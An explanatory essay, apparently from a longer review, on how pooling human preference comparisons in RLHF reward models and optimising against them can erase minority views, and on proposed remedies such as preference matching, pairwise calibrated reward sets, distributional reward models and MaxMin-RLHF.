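Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B therefore ranks first, even though most people prefer A. Pooling helps the minority here only because the dataset includes C. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The majority could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

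The Borda count does not reflect how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model gives answers that include it a lower score.

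More comparisons would not solve this. If the poorer students gained only 1 point, leaving the information out would be better on average, yet everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. A developer would have to ask people how much the answer matters to them and decide how to compare one person's rating with another's.

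They also found that pooling works well when people's valuations vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. This condition is more plausible for clarity or correct arithmetic than for contested items, where one answer may matter far more than another to a particular group.

### From a narrow majority to a uniform answer

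Training a language model to maximise the scores can then remove the disagreement they preserve. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a 51–49 split in preferences. An accurate reward model gives the majority's answer a slightly higher score, and a language model trained only to maximise the score gives that answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, states the same result for any number of answers.

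Developers normally limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving one over the other equal the odds that raters prefer it, raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share of the model's answers, τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
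| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model and also keeps the model's answers varied. Because τ controls both, a developer who lets the model move further from the reference model also reduces the variety of its answers.

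Choosing one winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to local questions were acceptable. For example, a reasonable answer to when Malaysia became independent could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people.

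This shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they were applying different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. Participants' written reasons, which the researchers also cite, are better evidence for the cultural interpretation than the percentage is. Sometimes a single answer could also satisfy everyone, for instance by giving both dates.

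### Remedies that keep the distribution

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty, preference matching, that makes the trained model give answers in the proportions the reward model predicts. If the reward model predicts a 60–40 split, the language model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. The method is meant only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 10% of raters get a sum wrong, the model should not get it wrong 10% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes Soft Preference Learning, which separates the standard penalty's two effects, keeping answers varied and keeping the model close to its starting point, so that developers can control variety directly.

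Preference matching reproduces errors in the recorded split in the model's answers, and a random sample of 100 people can easily be off by ten points on one item. It also reproduces the effect of random choices. In the earlier example, where random answers lowered A's share from 70% to 57%, a matching model would give A only 57% of the time.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward models that score A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model. A chatbot can then show answers from several language models, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

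Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed does not depend on the size of the population. For each pair of answers, A and B, they compare the share of models that prefer A with the share of people who do. A number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared gap between these shares below ε. This follows from random sampling. If a developer could copy the complete preferences of k randomly chosen people, the share of them who prefer A on any pair would have a variance of at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the variance is at most 0.01, so the typical gap, averaged over all pairs of answers, is at most ten percentage points.

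This is a strong theoretical argument for a small panel, but nobody can ask 25 people about every pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues instead build their reward models from pooled judgments, adding one model at a time to correct the remaining error. The resulting sets of models were better calibrated than the best possible single ranking. That is a low bar, because a single ranking predicts unanimous agreement on every pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split.

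The method does not require a record of who made each comparison, but its data should include several judgments of each pair. With three judgments, a pair that divides people evenly can only appear as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, not 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated set of reward models would then have an average squared error of 0.083 on such pairs, equivalent to a typical gap of 29 percentage points. This added error is the same for every set, so it does not systematically favour the wrong one, but it makes good and bad sets hard to tell apart in a small dataset.

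Pairwise calibration gives small groups little protection. Leaving out a group that makes up 1% of the population adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect set of reward models. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove models that disagree unusually often with the population, but this safeguard against extreme views could also remove models that represent a small group with distinctive values.

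Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which need only ordinary comparisons. The models give each answer a range of possible scores, and the range is wider where hidden context seems to matter. They tested the method on the HH dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on either kind of judgment alone, the observed text explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores, but this fell to 53% when they combined the two. The method had detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater followed.

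They then ranked answers by the low end of each range. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a reward model with standard training scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The better version of the new method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. For contested values, though, this cautious rule could work against a minority. If a few people strongly want an answer that others dislike, the low end of its range reflects the people who dislike it, and a bland alternative may win.

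### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead try to improve the result for whichever group the model serves worst. They first proved that a model trained on one pooled reward falls short of a group's ideal model by at least an amount proportional to

d × (1 − η) / τ²

where η is the group's share of the population and d measures how much its preferences stand out from those of other groups. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons does not remove the shortfall. A group's distinctiveness matters more than its size in this formula. Reducing its share from 10% to 1% raises the minimum shortfall by only a tenth, while doubling d doubles it.

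They also tested a single reward model on comparisons by two groups of users with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Majority to minority users in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy if the test has the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
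| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip would. But a developer who tested it on a representative mix of users would see 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than with equal groups. The drop in accuracy for the minority shows up only if the developer tests each group separately.

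The proposed remedy first sorts raters into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains one language model, at each step improving the score of whichever group currently scores lowest.

The max-min models won 56% to 60% of comparisons against the original model when judged by the minority's preferences. Models trained on a single reward won 45% to 46% with a 10-to-1 mix and 52% to 54% with an equal mix. The equal mix is the fairer comparison, because the max-min models apparently also learned from equal numbers of users in each group. With 50 test prompts, a difference that small could be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method works when the minority is scarce in the data.

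The method is difficult to use with a small sample. The dataset has to identify each rater and include enough comparisons from each to show which group they belong to. A random panel of 145 people contains on average one or two members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so their personal tastes would stand in for the whole group's.

Looking for the worst-off group also magnifies chance errors. If a model serves ten groups equally well and each estimate has a standard error of five points, the group that looks worst off will on average appear about eight points worse off than it is. Training will then favour that group only because of chance error.

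More data would also not make different groups' scores comparable. Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between a group's scores, so one group's reward model could happen to score every answer 100 points higher than the others do. That group would then never have the lowest score, and training would ignore it. Developers have to put the groups on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the reference model. Even then, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

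### Would a census suffer the same loss?

A defender of small datasets could object that minority views would disappear even if the whole population took part. Judging this objection requires separating two errors. Sampling error, in the broad sense used here, is the gap between the split of opinion recorded in the dataset and the true split in the population, and a perfect census would remove it. Aggregation error is the gap that remains between the true split and the model's behaviour when the dataset records that split exactly, so a census would not change it.

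When a population splits 52–48 on a question, a random panel of 145 people records the wrong majority nearly a third of the time. The table compares a census with a panel that happens to record 46% for A, again assuming a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

| Data | Recorded share for A | A's share of the model's answers, τ = 0.1 | With preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 52% | 69% | 52% |
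| Panel of 145 | 46% | 17% | 46% |

The objection is partly right, because the census also produces a model that exaggerates the majority's view. But ordinary optimisation turns the panel's six-point error into a 52-point difference in the model's answers, while preference matching keeps it at six points. On a 90–10 item, almost any random panel would produce nearly the same model as a census, and both models would almost never give the minority's answer.

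Any method that produces a single ranking will have some aggregation error. Qiu extended a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to sampled preferences. When there are three or more answers and any ranking is possible, no method can always meet all three of these conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking two answers using only people's views of those two, and settling on an order as the sample grows. The Bradley–Terry model breaks the second condition, which is why a duplicate description of food changed the order of romance and art. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that reproduce the distribution, because they don't choose one ranking.

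Aggregation error is also easier to correct later. If a dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can retrain the model with a method that gives minorities more weight, but no method can recover the preferences of people who weren't asked.
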